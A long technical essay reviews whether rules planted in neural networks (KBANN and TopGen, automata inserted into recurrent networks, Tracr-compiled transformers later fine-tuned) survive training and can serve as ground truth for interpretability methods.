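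Towell and Shavlik listed as a limitation of KBANN that the planted rules may lack a term the task requires. The network then modifies its existing terms to compensate, which often shifts their meaning considerably. Earlier in the article, they reported that the meanings of units are usually quite stable. The two statements are compatible if stability depends on having enough terms, but anyone who plants rules for a real problem is unlikely to know beforehand whether the rules have enough. They recommended that a program at least flag rules whose units have shifted a lot in meaning, so that a person can review them, but they did not describe how it would detect such a shift.

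A missing term can damage a rule that was correct. Suppose A holds if B and C are both true, and also if D and E are both true, but a researcher plants only the first rule. KBANN builds one unit for A, with links of weight 4 from B and C, near-zero links from D and E, and a bias of 6. This unit gives the right answer for 13 of the 16 combinations of the four conditions. It is wrong for the three in which D and E are both true but at least one of B and C is false.

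No weights can make this unit correct in all 16 cases. The weights from B and C would have to add up to more than the bias, and so would the weights from D and E, so all four would total more than twice the bias. But the weights from B and D must add up to no more than the bias, and so must the weights from C and E, so the same four can total at most twice the bias. The best possible score is 15, which the unit can reach by missing either the case in which only D and E are true or the case in which only B and C are true. For example, it misses only the B and C case with weights of 2 each from B and C, weights of 4 each from D and E, and a bias of 7.

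If the training data contain many examples with only D and E true and few with only B and C true, the second result has the lower error. The unit then gives the wrong answer when only B and C are true, a case the planted rule got right. A perfectly faithful extraction would agree with the planted rule on 12 of the 16 combinations and with the true rules on 15, so it would appear slightly wrong when compared with either. With one more unit for "D and E", the network could have kept the planted rule and given the right answer for every combination.

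In *Heuristically Expanding Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Opitz and Shavlik (1993) claimed that if rules are missing, training can corrupt even planted rules that were correct at the start. In a later article, *Connectionist Theory Refinement*, they planted a small rule set with two rules for an intermediate conclusion, then trained the network on examples from a version that had a third rule. The network never completely learned when the final conclusion holds, and too little data could not have been the reason, because they used every possible example.

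### Why training changes useful units first

The missing term explains why something has to change, but not why gradient descent would change a useful planted unit in particular. Sutton had given a reason for this in 1986. His paper, *Two Problems With Backpropagation and Other Steepest-Descent Learning Procedures For Networks*, starts from the formula for gradient descent, also known as steepest descent:

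Δw = −ρ∇J(w)

Here J is the error, w is all the weights, ρ is a positive number that sets the step size, and ∇J(w) lists how strongly the error responds to each weight. The weights that affect the error most therefore change most. Sutton's first objection was that this makes learning slow. An error surface often curves far more steeply in some directions than in others, and steps small enough for the steep directions are much too small for the rest.

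His second objection is that steepest descent mostly changes the features that the network already finds most useful. A weight can have a large effect on the error only if its unit already influences the output, and a unit usually has a lot of influence because it has proved useful. In Sutton's example, an output unit receives signals from three hidden units, A, B and C, through links with weights of 0.1, 1 and 10. Other things being equal, a change in the weights leading into C affects the output ten times as much as the same change in B and a hundred times as much as in A. If new examples require a new feature, steepest descent therefore mostly changes C, although C is the most useful of the three and A is almost idle. Sutton thought a network should instead try out new features in idle units, where they would do no harm, and protect units that have proved useful. Even if C's feature stopped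 being useful, he thought it would be better to weaken its link to the output and leave its incoming weights alone, because the network could then quickly bring the feature back.

The units that KBANN plants are in C's position from the start, since their links have weights of 4 and the added links have weights near zero. But the update to a hidden unit's incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weight times the slope of the logistic function at its net input. For a planted unit with a net input of −2, this product is 4 × 0.105, or about 0.42. For an added unit with an outgoing weight of 0.1 and a net input near zero, it is 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.025, so the planted unit changes about 17 times as fast. But for a planted unit with a net input of −10, the product is only about 0.0002, far less than for the added unit. Sutton's argument therefore applies to planted rules that nearly match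 an example, and much less to those that are far from matching.

Sutton argued from the mathematics of gradient descent and did not measure how often networks lose useful features. He was also thinking of networks that learn one set of examples and then another. In KBANN, the planted rules take the place of the earlier learning, and the training examples arrive together. If the rules handle many of those examples correctly, training on those examples counteracts updates that damage the rules. Sutton's argument gives good reason to check whether a planted unit has kept its meaning, but it does not show that most planted units lose theirs.

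### Spare units for new features

Adding unassigned hidden units lets new features form outside the assigned units during training. Towell and colleagues added five such units in the splice-junction experiments. Each unit received input from only one window of the DNA, and half of each window overlapped the next. They borrowed this arrangement from computer vision, where a unit may receive input from only a small patch of an image. Using more units with shorter windows, or a different overlap, made no significant difference to accuracy.

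Several design choices were meant to make the result easier to interpret. For example, each new unit could influence only one output, so two outputs could not use the same unit in different ways. The rules extracted from the trained network were either modified versions of the planted rules or descriptions of the new features. One of the new rules listed six particular nucleotides between positions −5 and 5.

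The planted units kept their names from the original rules, but the new ones had no names, so Towell and colleagues labelled each by its output and its stretch of DNA. Unlike a name such as "minus-35", this label doesn't describe what the unit detects. Unlike a planted unit, a new unit can just as well learn to turn on when its feature is absent, with a negative link to the output, as when it is present, with a positive one. To avoid double negatives, they reversed the signs of units with negative biases before extraction and adjusted the biases of the units above them. The reversed network gives the same answers, but the rule extracted for a reversed unit describes one that turns on exactly when the trained unit turns off.

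Whether the planted rules remain ground truth depends on how much training changes them, and Towell and colleagues did not report whether they changed less when the network had spare units. By Sutton's argument, near-zero starting weights would make the spare units slow to take over, and training might alter the planted rules before those units became useful.

### TopGen

Opitz and Shavlik's program TopGen adds spare units where the trained network makes mistakes, instead of adding them all in advance. *Dynamically adding symbolically meaningful nodes to knowledge-based neural networks* (1995) describes the program in full.

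TopGen first trains an ordinary KBANN network. It then goes through the training examples and keeps two counts for each unit, one for errors that arise because the unit is off when it should be on, and one for the reverse. It uses these counts to choose where to add units, builds several enlarged networks, trains them, and scores each on examples that it has set aside. The best network so far becomes the starting point for the next round. An OR unit turns on if any of its planted conditions holds, and an AND unit turns on only if all of them do, so there are four kinds of repair:

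| Existing unit | Off when it should be on | On when it should be off |
|---|---|---|
| OR unit | Add a unit below it as another alternative | Put an AND unit above it that also requires a new unit |
| AND unit | Put an OR unit above it that also accepts a new unit | Add a unit below it as a further condition |

The new units that detect features have links from all the inputs, and training determines what they respond to. In the example with B, C, D and E, the unit for A is an AND unit that is off when it should be on. TopGen would put an OR unit above it and add a second unit beside it. The second unit could learn "D and E", so the planted unit would no longer have to cover both rules.

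All four repairs add something, because ordinary training is already good at removing what is unnecessary. Opitz and Shavlik report that KBANN networks are good at dropping unnecessary rules and conditions, less good at adding conditions, and unable to add rules or invent new terms. Training can therefore correct a planted rule set more easily if it contains too much than if it contains too little.

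*Connectionist Theory Refinement* tested TopGen on new versions of the promoter and splice-junction tasks and on a third task, recognising ribosome-binding sites in DNA. The paper reports how much a third program, REGENT, reduced the error rates of both KBANN and TopGen, and TopGen's improvement over KBANN can be calculated from these figures.

| Task | Hidden units in the KBANN network | Average with TopGen | Approximate reduction in errors |
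|---|---|---|---|
| Ribosome-binding sites | 18 | 42.1 | 2% |
| Splice junctions | 21 | 28.4 | 6% |
| Promoters | 31 | 40.2 | 15% |

The gains are modest and do not rise with the number of added units. On the ribosome task, TopGen more than doubled the number of hidden units for almost no gain. It also stopped improving after trying 10 to 30 networks. Opitz and Shavlik say this is because every network it considers contains the whole original KBANN network.

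This property makes TopGen look safer for planted rules than it is. TopGen keeps every planted unit and link, but it retrains their weights along with all the others. The first round of training happens before it adds any units, and could already have damaged a correct planted rule by then. The new units make it possible for training to repair the rule, but once a new unit covers the cases that the rule used to handle, the remaining error does little to push training toward that repair. Opitz and Shavlik compared the programs by accuracy and size, which don't measure how many of the correct rules survived.

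REGENT does not even guarantee that the planted units stay in place. *An Anytime Approach to Connectionist Theory Refinement* (Opitz, 1995) describes TopGen's refinements as "local" and REGENT's as "global". REGENT keeps a population of 20 trained networks, splits the hidden units of two of them into groups, and combines the groups into new networks. It tends to keep strongly linked units together, so that whole rules move from one network to another, and it adjusts the biases to preserve each unit's original function as an AND or an OR. It made fewer errors than TopGen on all three tasks. When Opitz and Shavlik inspected some of its networks, they found large parts that were either unused or duplicates of other groups of units. A planted rule in such a network may exist in several working copies, so removing one copy to test whether the network still depends on the rule could hardly change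 the network's answers.

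## Finite automata inserted into recurrent networks

KBANN's networks take in a whole example at once. In the same years, Christian Omlin and C. Lee Giles planted rules in recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time. They inserted parts of a grammar, trained the network on example strings, extracted a grammar from the trained network and compared it with what they had inserted. They treated any difference as an effect of training. In *Fool's Gold*, John Kolen objected that the extraction itself can create the grammar attributed to the network. If so, a difference could just as well come from the extraction as from training.

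### From transitions to weights

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states. It begins in a start state and reads a string one symbol at a time, moving after each symbol to a state that depends only on its current state and that symbol. It accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state. Each possible move, such as "from state 3, on symbol 1, go to state 5", is a transition, and these are the rules that Omlin and Giles inserted. The strings that an automaton accepts form a regular language, which can also be described by a regular grammar.

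For example, an automaton with two states, "even" and "odd", can accept exactly the strings of zeros and ones that have an even number of ones. It starts in "even", which is also its accepting state. It switches states when it reads a one and stays in the same state when it reads a zero.

A recurrent network carries information from one symbol to the next in the outputs of its state units. In a second-order network, each weight multiplies the product of a state unit's output and an input unit's output:

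S_j(t+1) = g(b_j + Σ W_jik S_i(t) I_k(t))

Here S_i(t) is the output of state unit i after t symbols, I_k(t) is 1 if the next symbol is symbol k and 0 otherwise, b_j is a bias, g is the logistic function, and the sum runs over all i and k. Each weight therefore corresponds to one combination of state and symbol, as a transition does. This is why Giles and Omlin, in *Inserting rules into recurrent neural networks*, call the insertion a straightforward mapping of rules into weights.

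Suppose state i should lead to state j on symbol k. With one unit per state and a bias of −H/2 for each, three large weights are enough to encode this transition. The weight from the pair (i, k) to unit j is H, the weight from the same pair back to unit i is −H, and the weight to the unit that gives the network's answer is H if j is an accepting state and −H otherwise. If unit i is on when symbol k arrives, unit j receives H − H/2 = H/2 and turns on, while unit i receives −H − H/2 and turns off. A transition from a state to itself omits the −H weight back to unit i.

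Because each transition has its own weights, a researcher can insert some transitions and let the network learn the rest through training. Omlin and Giles (1992), in *Training Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hints*, found that even weak hints of this kind seemed to make training converge about ten times as fast. The speedup is evidence that the hints gave training a useful start, but it does not show whether the inserted transitions were still present when training ended.

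### How firmly the states hold

The size of H determines whether the network can keep its state. The table shows the output of the "even" unit in the two-state example while the network reads a run of zeros. The unit starts at 1 and should stay on. The "odd" unit starts at 0, and its output is always one minus the value shown.

| Strength H | After 1 zero | After 5 zeros | After 10 zeros | In the long run |
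|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

With a strength of 3 or 4, the two units converge until their outputs no longer distinguish the states. With a strength of 8, they stay apart however long the run is.

In *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) trace the poor performance of trained networks on long strings to unstable internal states. They prove that a simple algorithm can construct a second-order network whose states are stable. Because of this proof, the inserted automaton is ground truth in a network built this way, at least until the network is trained further.

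But strong insertion also makes a wrong transition harder to correct, for the same reason that saturated KBANN units were hard to change. When the "even" unit reads its first zero, the slope of its logistic function is about 0.15 at a strength of 3 and 0.018 at a strength of 8. The same error signal therefore produces an update about eight times smaller at the higher strength.

### From activity to an automaton

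The usual extraction methods divide up the space of possible state-unit outputs. Kolen and Kremer's *A Field Guide to Dynamical Recurrent Networks* (2001) describes the version that Giles and colleagues introduced in 1990. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Divide the range of each state unit into equal intervals, which cuts the whole space into box-shaped cells. Three units with two intervals each give eight cells.
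2. Feed strings to the network and note which cell it is in after every symbol. Each cell it visits becomes a state of the automaton.
3. Whenever a symbol takes the network from one cell to another, record a transition.
4. Simplify the result by merging states that no further input could tell apart. This gives the minimal automaton, the smallest one that accepts the same strings.

Watrous and Kuhn instead placed the cuts using histograms of each unit's responses to a collection of strings. In both versions the researcher chooses how to cut, and the network's weights do not determine that choice.

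The last step also affects any comparison with the inserted rules. Suppose someone inserts the two-state automaton with a single mistake, so that a one in state "even" leads back to "even". The automaton can then never reach "odd", and its minimal version has one state instead of two. Because one wrong weight pattern can remove a whole state, the number of differences between two minimal automata is a poor measure of how many transitions training has changed.

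### Rule revision

In the main experiment of *Rule revision with recurrent neural networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) trained a network to recognise a regular language whose grammar they had generated at random, so they knew the correct rules. They inserted some rules from this grammar and some incorrect ones. After training, they extracted an automaton from the network and compared its rules with the inserted ones. Training had preserved the correct rules and corrected the incorrect ones. As in the MONKS experiments, recovering every inserted rule would have meant that training had failed to correct the incorrect ones.

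The random grammar also makes it less likely that the extracted automaton is an artifact of the extraction method. An automaton with ten states and two symbols has 20 transitions, each of which can lead to any of ten states, so there are 10^20 possible transition tables. More than 10^13 remain after dividing by the 10! ways of renaming the states. A method that imposed its own structure on the network would hardly produce the right table by accident. It might still do so if a researcher tries several ways of dividing the space and keeps the automaton that best fits the training strings, because this choice shifts the result towards the correct grammar, much as retraining the biases did in MofN.

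Omlin and Giles defined an incorrect rule differently in 1996 and 1993. In 1996 it was a rule that did not belong to the random grammar. In Giles and Omlin's *Extraction, Insertion and Refinement of Symbolic Rules* (1993), it was a rule inconsistent with the training data. A rule can therefore be incorrect by the 1996 definition but not by the 1993 one, if no training string exposes the error. Gradient descent can't be expected to correct such a rule. The update to a weight W_jik contains the factor S_i(t) × I_k(t), so it stays close to zero if unit i is never on when symbol k arrives. Transitions that the training strings never use stay in the network whether they are correct or not, so some rules may survive training only because the data never tested them.

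### Kolen's objection

Kolen started from the definition of a state in automata theory, where two situations belong to the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. Extraction methods group situations that lie close together in the network's state space, but this closeness does not guarantee that they will lead to the same outputs.

To show this, he constructed a network with three state units and no input symbols. It outputs A or B, depending on whether the first unit is below zero. He ran it from 1,000 starting points within a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step the points lay on both sides of the boundary between A and B, and after fifty steps they had spread over the whole region in which the network moves. An extraction method that treated the 1,000 points as one state would find that this state sometimes leads to A and sometimes to B, so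 the network would look random even though it is deterministic.

Using smaller cells only postpones the problem. One of Kolen's simpler examples doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops whatever comes before the decimal point. Each step doubles the width of a cell, so a cell 0.01 wide covers the whole range after seven steps, and a cell a thousand times narrower covers it after only 17.

Kolen's other objection is that the observer's choice of cells can determine what kind of language the system appears to produce. He imagined an observer who looks at a dot on a spinning wheel at regular intervals and writes "l" if the dot is on the left and "r" if it is on the right. This produces runs of r's followed by runs of l's of nearly the same length. Recognising such sentences from wheels turning at many speeds requires a memory that can count any number of r's and check the l's against them.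 No finite automaton can do that, and the language is context-free, one class above the regular languages. If the observer divides the circle into three regions, three counts have to match, and the language moves up another class to context-sensitive, even though the wheels are the same. Kolen concluded that the researcher's bias is what makes a system equivalent to a finite automaton.

The wheel poses only a limited problem for rule revision, because it produces languages above the regular class only when wheels of many speeds are pooled. A single wheel produces at most three different sentences with two regions, and at most seven with three. A finite automaton can recognise any finite set of sentences, so a single wheel's language is regular under either division. The single wheel is the relevant case here because Omlin and Giles extracted an automaton from one trained network at a time.

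The choice of cells can still cause errors in a single planted network. In the two-state example with a strength of 3 and no training, the "even" and "odd" units stand at 0.66 and 0.34 after the string 000, and at 0.34 and 0.62 after 1000. The two strings should end in different cells, because 000 has an even number of ones and 1000 has an odd number. They do if a researcher cuts each unit's range at 0.5. If the researcher uses three equal intervals instead, all four values fall in the middle one, so both strings end in the same cell. Anyone comparing this result with the inserted automaton would wrongly conclude that training had destroyed the distinction between even and odd. With a strength of 8, both ways of cutting keep the two states apart.

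### Replies to the objection

The main theoretical reply comes from *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks* (Casey, 1996), which proves that a network that actually carries out a finite-state computation must organise its state space to mimic the states of the minimal automaton for that computation. The division into states is therefore a property of such a network, and a good extraction method recovers it rather than imposing it.

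Casey's theorem does not show that a particular trained network meets its condition. A network may classify every test string correctly and still lose track of its state on longer strings, as the two-state example does with a strength of 3. So Kolen and Casey can both be right about different networks. Kolen later took a milder view than in his original paper, writing in the *Field Guide* that extraction works well for some networks but can break down when their internal dynamics are at the edge of chaos.

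For some trained networks, no finite automaton is correct. Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, accept that recurrent networks can reliably hold an automaton's states as regions of their state space, but show that they can also learn languages that no finite automaton can process. An automaton extracted from such a network is an approximation, however carefully someone divides the state space into cells. However, Maass and Orponen, in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*, showed that even arbitrarily small noise reduces systems with continuous states to the power of finite automata. This limits how much a noisy network could do with the fine distinctions in Kolen's examples. But an automaton equivalent to such a network may need a great many states, and a coarse grid could still miss most of them.

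For rule revision, Casey's theorem implies that any network that reliably computes the random grammar has to mimic the same minimal automaton, whether or not anyone inserted rules in it. Finding the correct automaton after training is therefore good evidence about what the network computes, but it does not show that the inserted weights still perform the computation. Training might have moved a state to another unit or spread it over several, and the extracted automaton would look the same after merging and renaming states. When Omlin and Giles report that training preserved a rule, their evidence supports this only for the transition as a step in the automaton. To know whether training kept or rerouted the mechanism, one would have to check the weights that originally carried it.

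Kolen conceded that a network's actual dynamics may be inconsequential to an engineer who only wants to obtain a finite automaton and will then discard the network. Omlin and Giles's procedure can therefore succeed at repairing a grammar even if his objection holds. The objection matters when someone uses the extracted automaton as an account of how the network works, as they must if it is to serve as ground truth.

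Later extraction methods depend less on how the state space is partitioned. Vahed and Omlin (2004), in *A Machine Learning Method for Extracting Symbolic Knowledge from Recurrent Neural Networks*, acknowledged that the shortcuts needed to make clustering computationally feasible can lower fidelity, perhaps even on the training strings. Their alternative infers the automaton only from the network's inputs and outputs. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, used exact learning, in which an algorithm queries the network about whether it accepts a particular string and whether the current automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, the algorithm revises it to fit a counterexample, a string on which it and the network disagree. They aimed for an automaton whose classifications are observably equivalent to the network's, since guaranteeing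 the same answer on every possible string is much harder.

By this standard, extraction can work well. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, obtained faithful automata from networks trained on each of the Tomita languages, a standard set of small regular languages. But a method like Vahed and Omlin's, which uses only inputs and outputs, avoids Kolen's objection by ignoring the network's internal states. It therefore cannot distinguish an inserted automaton from a different mechanism that accepts the same strings.

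## A compiled token counter fine-tuned to count another token

The automata that Omlin and Giles extracted did not show whether the inserted weights still produced the network's behavior. This is easier to check in a compiled transformer, where each step of the program has its own attention head or MLP layer. A researcher can examine that head or layer after further training and see what it now computes.

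In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Samyak Jain, Robert Kirk, Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues compiled a transformer that counts the letter a in a string, fine-tuned it to count the letter b, and checked whether the old counter survived. This depended on the learning rate and on a regularity in the training strings.

### From a program to attention heads and MLP layers

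RASP programs use two kinds of variable. A sequence operation holds one value for each position in the string, such as the letter there or the position's number, starting from 0. A selector is a yes-or-no grid of which positions each position should read from. Instructions that change values in place become MLP layers, and instructions that average the selected values become attention heads.

By default, Lindner and colleagues' compiler, Tracr, stores a variable as a category. Each possible value gets its own dimension, which holds 1 if the variable has that value and 0 otherwise. An MLP layer can then work as a lookup table. For an attention head, Tracr builds two matrices. One gives each selected position a score of 1 and every other position 0, and the other determines what information the head copies and where it writes the result. Tracr multiplies the scores by 100 before the head turns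 them into attention weights, so the head divides its attention evenly among the selected positions and gives practically none to the rest.

A selector can also be empty, but a head's attention weights always add up to 1, so the head has to attend to something. Tracr therefore requires a marker at the start of every string, and a head with nothing to select attends to it.

The counter that Jain and colleagues compiled has four steps:

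1. Give every a in the string the value 1 and every other letter the value 0.
2. Build a selector that matches these values against the position numbers. Position 1, which holds the second letter, then selects every a.
3. Count the selected positions.
4. Copy the count to the output.

The third step is hard for an attention head, which can only average. If three letters each hold the value 1, their average is 1, and so is the average of ten. Tracr therefore makes the head attend to the marker as well as to the selected letters, and only the marker contributes a value of 1. With n selected letters, the head divides its attention among n + 1 positions and outputs x = 1/(n + 1). The next MLP layer converts this to the count, n = 1/x − 1. For three a's, the head outputs 1/4 and the MLP layer returns 3.

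The compiled model has three blocks, each with one attention head and one MLP. Under Tracr's rules, the MLP in the first block identifies the a's, the second block counts them, and the head in the third block copies the result. The head in the second block is therefore the natural place to look for the counter after training. Before training, it attends only to a's.

### Two ways to pass the same test

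Jain and colleagues made the fine-tuning strings from randomly drawn letters, but in a chosen share of the strings they fixed the difference between the number of b's and the number of a's. If there is always one more b than a, a model can get the right answer on those strings by counting a's and adding 1, without counting b's.

| String contains | Count a | Count a, add 1 | Count b |
|---|---|---|---|
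| 3 a's and 4 b's | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 a's and 6 b's | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 a's and 6 b's | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The first two strings have the fixed difference, and both methods pass. Only the third string tells them apart.

Fine-tuning can leave the planted function f intact and apply a new function g to its output, giving g(f(string)). Here f counts the a's and g adds 1. Jain and colleagues call g a wrapper, and say that they could often trace it to particular components in the later half of the model. They call a planted capability strongly relevant to a new task if some g turns its output into the correct answer on every input, and weakly relevant if g does so only on the fine-tuning data. Counting a's is only weakly relevant to counting b's. The first and third strings both have 3 a's but need different answers, so no function of the number of a's can be right for both.

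Jain and colleagues fine-tuned for 10,000 steps of 96 strings each, at four learning rates (the step size ρ in Sutton's formula) from 0.1 to 0.0001. Most weights in a compiled model are zero, which made training unstable, so they first added a little random noise to the weights. The noise was too weak to reduce accuracy, but, like the near-zero links in KBANN, it provided small nonzero weights outside the planted mechanism that training could build on.

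### What the fine-tuned models answered

The table shows how often the models gave the correct number of b's, in per cent.

| Learning rate | Trained and tested without the fixed difference | Trained with it in every string, tested with it | Trained with it in every string, tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.7 |
| 0.01 | 98.8 | 98.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.001 | 27.2 | 94.3 | 2.2 |
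| 0.0001 | 28.7 | 98.3 | 0.2 |

When every training string had the fixed difference, the models learned a shortcut at every learning rate. They did well on new strings with the difference and almost always failed on strings without it. When the training strings didn't have the difference, the models learned to count b's at the two higher learning rates but not at the two lower ones.

The 27% and 29% in the last two rows are not much better than guessing. One string that Jain and colleagues print has 46 letters, and if the letters of such a string are drawn evenly from an alphabet of nine, a model that always answers 5 is right about 19% of the time. The same two models gave the correct number of a's for only 26% and 11% of the strings, so after fine-tuning at a low learning rate they no longer reliably gave the planted answer and had not learned the new one.

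A few exceptions to the fixed difference were enough to prevent the shortcut if the learning rate was high. At a learning rate of 0.1, a model still counted b's perfectly when 90% of its training strings had the difference. At 0.01, accuracy on strings without the difference was 97% when 80% of the training strings had it, and 39% when 90% did. At 0.001, accuracy fell to 2% once half of the training strings had it. The same training data can therefore leave a network with either a shortcut or a real counter, depending on the learning rate.

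### Where the second block attended

Attention in the second block largely followed this pattern. Jain and colleagues found that at a learning rate of 0.001, the model kept attending to a's with or without the fixed difference. At 0.01, it still attended to a's and gave b's almost no attention if every training string had the difference. The model shifted to attending mainly to b's only with a larger learning rate and no fixed difference, and some attention to a's remained. At 0.1 without the difference, training distorted the compiled pattern.

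The attention maps are good evidence about the models that took the shortcut. A head that gives b's almost no attention can hardly be counting them, so these models must have reached the right answers on the training strings another way, probably by using the number of a's.

The attention maps are weaker evidence that a counter of a's survived in the models that learned to count b's. An attention map shows where a head reads from, but not what the rest of the block does with the result. Suppose the head attends equally to a's and b's and nothing else has changed. On a string with 3 a's and 4 b's, it outputs 1/8, and the MLP layer returns 7, which is neither count. A model that counts b's correctly nearly every time must therefore have changed in some other way or give a's very little weight. So a model can still pay some attention to a's even if its counter of a's no longer works.

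The runs at low learning rates show that an intact attention pattern does not guarantee a correct count. At a learning rate of 0.001 without the fixed difference, the head still attended to a's, but the model gave the right number of a's for only about a quarter of the strings, so something after the head had changed.

Jain and colleagues also plotted the MLP layers' activations. After fine-tuning at 0.001 or 0.01, the activity associated with the letter a appeared in a different output channel. They count this as evidence that the old capability was still present. But it also means training had rerouted part of the mechanism, so a method that identified the new channel would be correct even though its answer differed from the compiler's record.

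### Removing the wrapper

If a wrapper sits on top of an intact counter, removing the wrapper should bring back the old answers. To find the wrapper, Jain and colleagues calculated the error on the old task of counting a's and multiplied each weight by the error's gradient with respect to that weight. The product estimates how much the error would fall if the weight were set to zero. They then zeroed the weights with the largest products.

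In compiled models fine-tuned with the fixed difference, zeroing a single weight raised accuracy at counting a's by over 60%, presumably in percentage points. The same procedure had no such effect on models trained without the difference. The models could have gained accuracy by always giving one common count, so Jain and colleagues checked the spread of the answers and found that the pruned models still gave many different counts.

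Zeroing one weight let the fine-tuned model count a's in most strings again, which is the study's best evidence that the planted counter was still working. The search for that weight used the correct answers to the old task, so it was itself a small amount of training. But zeroing one weight cannot build a new counter. The remaining weights must already have been able to count a's in most strings, and the zeroed weight must have been changing the fine-tuned model's result.

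The wrapper itself is less certain. Jain and colleagues' results table compares the answers with the number of a's and the number of b's, but not with the number of a's plus the fixed difference. For the model trained at 0.01 on strings that all had the difference, about 95% of the answers on strings without it matched neither number. The rule "count a, add the difference" would produce this result, but so would any other rule that gives wrong answers on such strings.

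### Training the old task back in

Jain and colleagues also introduced a test they call reverse fine-tuning. They took a model they had fine-tuned to count b's and trained it to count a's again, generally at a lower learning rate than before. They argue that if the old ability returns after a few small steps, fine-tuning cannot have altered it much.

Compiled models fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.01 regained the ability to count a's even when retrained at 0.0001, but those fine-tuned at 0.1 did not regain it even when retrained at 0.001. Jain and colleagues' baseline, a model that had learned to count b's and had never counted a's, learned to count a's only at a learning rate of 0.01, and needed more steps.

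Fast relearning does not prove that the old circuit was intact. Suppose fine-tuning had changed only the lookup table in the first block, so that it gave the value 1 to b's instead of a's. The model would contain no counter of a's, but training could restore one by changing a couple of weights, because the components that turn selected letters into a number would remain.

The table of answers makes this explanation less likely. If fine-tuning had produced a clean counter of b's, teaching it to count a's should be as hard as teaching the original counter of a's to count b's, because the two letters play the same role. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the original counter failed to learn to count b's, but the fine-tuned model relearned to count a's, so something specific to a's had probably survived in it. The comparison is imperfect because 10,000 steps of training had also filled in many weights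 that are zero in a compiled model, which alone could make a network easier to train. Even if something specific to a's did survive, it may have been only part of the counter.

### A program that suited its new task

The second compiled program finds the letter that comes fifth when a string's letters are put in alphabetical order. Its first block sorts the letters by comparing them, and its third block reads off the fifth. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned this model to find the letter at a different position in that order. They could again make a shortcut possible by choosing strings in which the new letter always came a fixed number of places after the old one in the alphabet.

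When trained without the regularity, the model was right on 91% of test strings at the smallest learning rate, where the counter had failed before. Its attention maps showed that it had kept the planted sorting step and changed only which letter it read off. At 0.001 and 0.01, training distorted the sorting step, and accuracy was 29% and 53%. At 0.1, training also distorted the sorting step, but accuracy reached 99%, so the model must have found another way to do the task. This method generalized less well to strings with the regularity, which were absent from training. It got 35% of them right, compared with 83% for the model that had kept the sorting step.

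The sorting model also largely avoided the shortcut. When every training string had the regularity, the sorting model trained at a learning rate of 0.0001 still got 89% of the strings without it right, compared with 0.2% for the counter. The planted sorting step explains the difference. It puts all the letters in order, so the model only has to read the letter at a different rank, whereas a count of a's gives no information about the number of b's. In Jain and colleagues' terms, the sorting step is strongly relevant to its new task and the counter is only weakly relevant.

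How long a planted mechanism lasts therefore depends partly on which steps differ between the old program and the new one. Training can switch the program from one rank to another by changing only the last step, but switching from counting a's to counting b's requires changing the first step, on which everything else depends.

The way Tracr writes its weights could also have protected the old mechanism. If Jain and colleagues kept the default factor of 100, a letter that the head does not select gets about 4 × 10^−44 times the attention of one that it does. The gradient for a letter's score is proportional to its share of the attention, so it is practically zero for the b's. Saturated units in KBANN create the same obstacle, which would make the counter hard to redirect whether or not the counter suited the data. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the last step of the rank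 program also uses an attention head that starts out ignoring the new letter, and training redirected that head even at the smallest learning rate.

### Models that learned to count

Researchers cannot vary how a compiled model first acquired its ability, so most experiments in the main text of Jain and colleagues' article use small transformers that learned to count by ordinary training. These had about three million parameters and six blocks. They learned five tasks on strings from an artificial grammar, including counting a's, b's and c's. Special tokens at the start of each string specified the task and the letter. Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to count only b's. They varied the share of counting examples in the original training that involved b's, from 0.1% to 30%.

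The results resemble those for the compiled counter. If counting b's had been rare in the original training and the fine-tuning strings always had one more b than a, the models again used the shortcut. At a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's and reduced accuracy on the new task. In reverse fine-tuning, the models could do the old task again after 100 to 1,000 steps if counting b's had been common, and after about 3,000 if it had been rare. The baseline needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate.

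In another experiment, Jain and colleagues gave some models three tokens that all meant "count". During the original training, the first appeared with all three letters and the other two only with a. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to count b's with the first token. Afterwards, the models could no longer count a's in strings that started with that token. They still counted a's perfectly in strings that started with either of the other two, provided that counting b's had been common enough in the original training. The old counter was therefore still usable without pruning or retraining, and fine-tuning had only stopped one of the tokens from triggering it.

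Jain and colleagues also tried to remove the ability by training models to give the number of b's when the tokens specified the number of a's. Reverse fine-tuning restored the correct answers about as quickly as before.

These findings suggest that the results for compiled models are not limited to hand-written weights. But they concern an ability, not a planted mechanism. Nobody wrote the counter in these models, so there is no record of which weights implemented it, and a model that still counts a's may use a different method than before.

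### What a probe can establish

Jain and colleagues' other main evidence for the learned models comes from linear probes. They trained a linear classifier on each block's output to predict the number of a's. The probes usually did about as well on the fine-tuned models as on the original ones. Accuracy dropped only if counting b's had been rare in the original training and the fine-tuning used the higher of two learning rates.

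A probe can show that the number of a's is readable from the activations, but not that the model uses it. In a freshly compiled Tracr model, for example, the values that identify the a's stay in the residual stream after the second block has counted them. A probe on the third block would find them easily, although nothing in that block uses them any more. Fine-tuning could likewise leave the count in the activations for every string without any effect on the answer, like the pattern units for conformation that may have survived in the DNA network.

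The distinction is easy to miss in this study because Jain and colleagues define a capability in terms of a probe. By their definition, a model has a capability if a linear layer trained on the output of some block gives the right answer for every input of the relevant kind. A successful probe therefore shows that the capability persists, but not that the planted mechanism is still ground truth, because the network may compute its output without using that mechanism.

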